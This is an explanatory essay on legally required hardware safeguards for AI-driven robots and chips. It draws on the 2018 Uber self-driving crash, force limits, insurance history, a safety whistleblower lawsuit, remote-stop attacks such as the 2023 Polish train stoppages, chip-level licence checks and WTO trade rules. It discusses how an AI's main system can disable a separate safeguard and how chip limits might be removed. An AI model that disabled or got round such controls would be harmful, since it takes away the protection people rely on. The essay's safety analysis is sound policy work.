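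A robot can make a dangerous movement even when nobody is attacking it. Feng and colleagues explain that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to such a movement, and that a text filter does not check whether a movement is physically safe.

A long record without an accident can be weak evidence that a system is safe. Before one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company's test fleet had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. That is roughly 560,000 miles, at a time when about one person died on American roads for every 90 million miles driven. A system far more dangerous than a human driver could easily have covered that distance without killing anyone.

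Hardware fails too, but engineers can estimate how often a contactor fails dangerously, and they cannot do the same for a learned model. The premise applies only to AI and the filters meant to interpret what it is doing. Other software can be simple enough to check thoroughly, such as a short program that compares a speed with a fixed limit, and many safety controllers run such programs. The evidence therefore does not support a law that bans software from every safeguard.

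### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's driving system hit her. The system's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. According to the NTSB's final report, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

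The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

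The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. After the preliminary investigation, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that this was done to reduce erratic behaviour by the car. According to the final report, that concern was the reason for the one-second delay in Uber's own software. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two other reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands if both sent them.

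Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A car moving at 10 mph has about a fifteenth of the energy it has at 39 mph. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph, at the top of the range in which the system could brake for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Herzberg would probably have had a much better chance of surviving if Uber had left the system on.

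The Uber case is good evidence that a separate safeguard can catch an error in the main system, as the protective circuits on the Therac-20 did. Volvo's braking did not depend on Uber's faulty classifications. However, it was not hardware-level enforcement, because it used software to recognise people and starting Uber's system disabled it. The premise that a separate safeguard would still work when the main system fails is therefore true only if the main system cannot switch it off.

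The safeguard also has to work alongside the AI without interfering with it. Uber's technical objections were real, but at least one had a simple solution. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's braking on.

A stop button would not have saved Herzberg. The car already had a red knob on the centre console that disengaged Uber's system, as well as an ordinary brake pedal, but the operator braked only after the impact. She was streaming a television show, had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The premise is therefore much stronger for safeguards that act automatically than for those that a person must operate.

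### Which harms can hardware measure?

A force sensor on a robot's wrist gives the same reading whether the AI is confused, hacked or working as intended. If the robot is crushing someone's hand, a limiter can cut the power without any information about why. Most other harms in the table are harder to handle.

| Harm | What a device could measure |
|---|---|
| A robot crushes a hand against a table | Force |
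| A driverless truck enters a walkway | Position |
| A company trains a larger model than its licence allows | Number of calculations, if someone adds them up across chips |
| A robot puts a full glass of milk on a sloping table | Nothing that a fixed limit could use |
| A robot follows an instruction to mix two dangerous chemicals | Nothing that a fixed limit could use |
| A model writes and launches a cyberattack | Nothing that distinguishes it from ordinary computing |

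Perlo and colleagues give the glass of milk as an example of a mistake a robot might make because it does not understand its surroundings. A limiter would allow the movement, just as it would have allowed the knife in Grover's experiment. In a cyberattack, the chip multiplies the same kinds of numbers as when the model writes a payroll program. To tell the two apart, a device would need another AI to understand the code, and that AI would have all the weaknesses of a software safeguard.

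Hardware can sometimes prevent harm by removing something the harm depends on. An AI on a computer with no network connection cannot attack other computers, and a robot cannot mix chemicals that are in a locked cabinet. These limits are reliable, but they also block legitimate uses, such as the AI answering customers or the robot using the chemicals for laboratory work.

Even a force limit is hard to set for some jobs. Lifting an 80-kilogram patient out of bed takes nearly 800 newtons, about 16 times the maximum for the weakest class of industrial robot in ISO 10218. A care robot that strong could badly injure someone if it pressed in the wrong place. Its limiter would have to allow large forces under the patient's back and only small ones elsewhere, which requires well-placed sensors and a reliable way to tell what the robot is touching.

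### Would makers fit the safeguards anyway?

Customers and insurers have often led manufacturers to make machines safer without a law. A factory that buys a dangerous robot may lose skilled workers and pay higher insurance premiums, so it has good reason to ask for certified safety functions. American fire insurers helped found the testing laboratory that became UL in 1894, and manufacturers sought its approval because buyers and insurers wanted it. Volvo made pedestrian braking standard on the XC90 when no US rule required it. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised US regulators to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, and they largely kept the promise.

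But that promise covered braking for other vehicles, not for pedestrians. Market pressure works best when the person at risk is the buyer or someone the buyer has to compensate. Pedestrians have no say in which safety features a car buyer pays for, and Herzberg was not Uber's customer.

Insurers cannot always make up for the lack of a legal requirement. A company in Hartford, Connecticut, began inspecting and insuring steam boilers in 1866, but boilers kept exploding. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state passed a boiler inspection law two years later. Insurers of humanoid robots have a further problem, because they have almost no accident records from which to calculate a premium.

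According to Uber, every system that federal safety standards required stayed on while the company's software drove its test car. The standards did not yet require automatic emergency braking, and Uber switched it off. This is only one case, and Uber had technical reasons that may not have applied to the required systems. Still, it suggests that a legal requirement can protect a safeguard after the product is sold, when the new owner finds it inconvenient.

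Some also claim that robot makers neglect safety work. Feng and colleagues write that the industry focuses on accurate algorithms and low costs, and often adds security as an afterthought. The most serious specific allegations concern Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure AI fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly.

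Gruendel says he warned that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). According to the law firm DDG's summary, the complaint also alleges that the company removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons, without the approval of its safety staff, and ended its efforts to certify the robot's safety. Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop.

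Figure AI denies the claims. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court, according to Notebookcheck. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that no trial had tested his allegations by 6 December 2026. In a separate suit, a former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him for questioning the safety of Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Because Grok is a chatbot, that case has little bearing on hardware.

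Unproven allegations are weak evidence for this premise, and an argument from incentives is more reliable. The premise is weak for robots in fenced factory cells, where the buyer wants the safeguard and existing law already requires a good deal. It is stronger for robots among the public, and strongest for limits on AI chips, which the chips' owners may want to remove.

### Would a requirement do more good than harm?

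Cost is the most common objection, and small firms would pay more per robot. Suppose certifying a force limiter costs €200,000 and its parts cost €300 per robot. A firm that sells 200 robots would pay €1,300 for each, while one that sells 20,000 would pay €310. Firms also face more paperwork when several laws apply at once. Perlo and colleagues called the overlap between the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation confusing, and warned that new rules written without regard to existing ones could make robots less safe.

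Small firms can avoid much of this cost by buying a certified limiter from a specialist, as machine builders already do with safety controllers. The supplier spreads the cost of certification over all its customers, although each firm still has to show that the limiter works in its own robot. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because their robots can hit as hard as those of large firms. An exemption for weak robots would be better, and ISO 10218 partly provides one by lowering its requirements for light, slow arms.

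A legal requirement could also freeze today's design, as China's could if it made the five-second circuit for humanoids compulsory too early. Legislatures and standards committees are both slow to revise their rules. The best protection is to put the principle in the statute and the numbers in a document that a regulator can update, with a clause allowing alternatives that are at least as safe. The federal rule on garage doors shows that this can work for a simple product.

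Remote stops raise a more serious problem because they give attackers a new target. In August 2023, people in Poland used radio transmitters to stop more than 20 trains. The railway's emergency stop signal was three tones with no encryption or authentication, so anyone with cheap equipment could send it. Nobody was hurt, since a stopped train is usually safe, but a stopped humanoid robot may not be. If an attacker stopped 10,000 walking robots at once and one in 100 fell over, 100 robots would fall, some of them near people. The Siemens experiment cannot rule out a much higher rate of falls.

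Most hardware safeguards need no remote control. A force limiter, a light curtain or a timer that cuts the power works locally, so a law can require one without giving outsiders access to the robot. Where a remote stop is worthwhile, as it may be for driverless taxis, the receiver can require a cryptographic signature and accept only commands to stop. The operator can also stop a large fleet in small groups.

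These measures leave some risks. Many machines stop automatically when they lose their radio link, which protects people if the link fails but also lets anyone with a jammer stop them. For each type of machine, the regulator has to decide whether an unwanted stop is more dangerous than a failure to stop.

Loss of sovereignty matters a great deal for a chip that needs permission from abroad, but little for a robot with a limiter that works on its own. An importing country's hospitals and ministries could come to depend on a foreign authority's signing key. Few countries could easily switch to their own hardware. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the processors AI needs.

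Gomes nevertheless supports limits in hardware. He argues that restricting access to AI models pushes users towards unsupervised providers and makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign ones, whereas checks in the chips could let models circulate more freely. He proposes that an international institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee these checks. Chips could also require signatures from several countries, so that no single government could shut them down. Both answers are reasonable in principle, but neither the institution nor a working multi-country signature scheme exists. Until they do, the objection is strong against expiring licences and much weaker against checks that only report a chip's location, such as those the Chip Security Act would allow.

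Exporters may complain that a hardware requirement is protectionism. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, in force since 1995, aims to keep technical regulations from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, according to the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014). Governments may still regulate to protect human safety, but a rule must not restrict trade more than necessary and must treat imported and domestic products alike.

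Under Article 2.8 of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, governments should specify requirements "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. Article 2.7 requires them to give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' rules as equivalent. A government could therefore readily defend a law that limited contact force, applied to all makers and followed an international standard, but would struggle to defend one that made every humanoid use one domestic company's safety controller. No such standard exists yet for walking robots. A government could still act early, but because there is no standard to follow, it would have to take the time to send its draft to other WTO members and consider their comments.

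### Naming a device or naming a result

A rule for humanoids could require a specific device, such as a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors, or a result, such as the robot coming to rest without striking anyone even if its main computer has crashed. Drone law includes examples close to both. According to Perlo and colleagues, the United Kingdom requires drones to be able to return safely to the ground after a system failure or loss of communication. The United States requires every drone to carry equipment that broadcasts its identity, location and altitude.

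The two kinds of rule depend on different premises.

| Premise | If the rule names a device | If the rule names a result |
|---|---|---|
| Software safeguards can fail | Lawmakers must be confident of this for every product covered | Lawmakers can leave it open, and a maker who relies on software must prove that it works |
| Separate hardware would hold | Must be true of the named device in every product covered | Each maker has to show that its own safeguard holds |
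| Hardware can measure the harm | Needed | Not strictly needed, but a tester must be able to measure the result |
| Makers will not act unless obliged | Needed | Needed |
| The good outweighs the harm | Harder to show, because the rule can freeze a design and restrict trade | Easier to show, although each maker has to pay for more evidence |

A rule that specifies a result therefore rests on fewer assumptions than one that names a device. It also suits a young technology, because nobody yet knows the best way to stop a walking robot. But compliance is harder to verify. If a rule allows one dangerous failure in ten million hours, no regulator can check this by watching the robot, and a maker with a persuasive but mistaken safety argument may get approval. A named device is much easier to inspect, because an official can open the cabinet, find the contactors and check that no cable from the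 AI's computer can hold them closed.

A regulator can combine the two. The rule could state the result and require it to hold both in the frozen-computer test described earlier and when the AI's computer sends the worst possible commands. It could also list one design that regulators will accept without further argument. A small firm could copy that design, and a firm with a better one could present evidence for it.

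This combination works well for force, speed and position, which a tester can measure in an afternoon, but poorly for a limit on an AI chip. A test of the chip would have to establish how hard it is for the owner to remove the limit, and a newly published flaw can change that result overnight. A government that wanted such a limit would probably have to name specific security features, and would then need much stronger evidence that those features withstand a determined owner.
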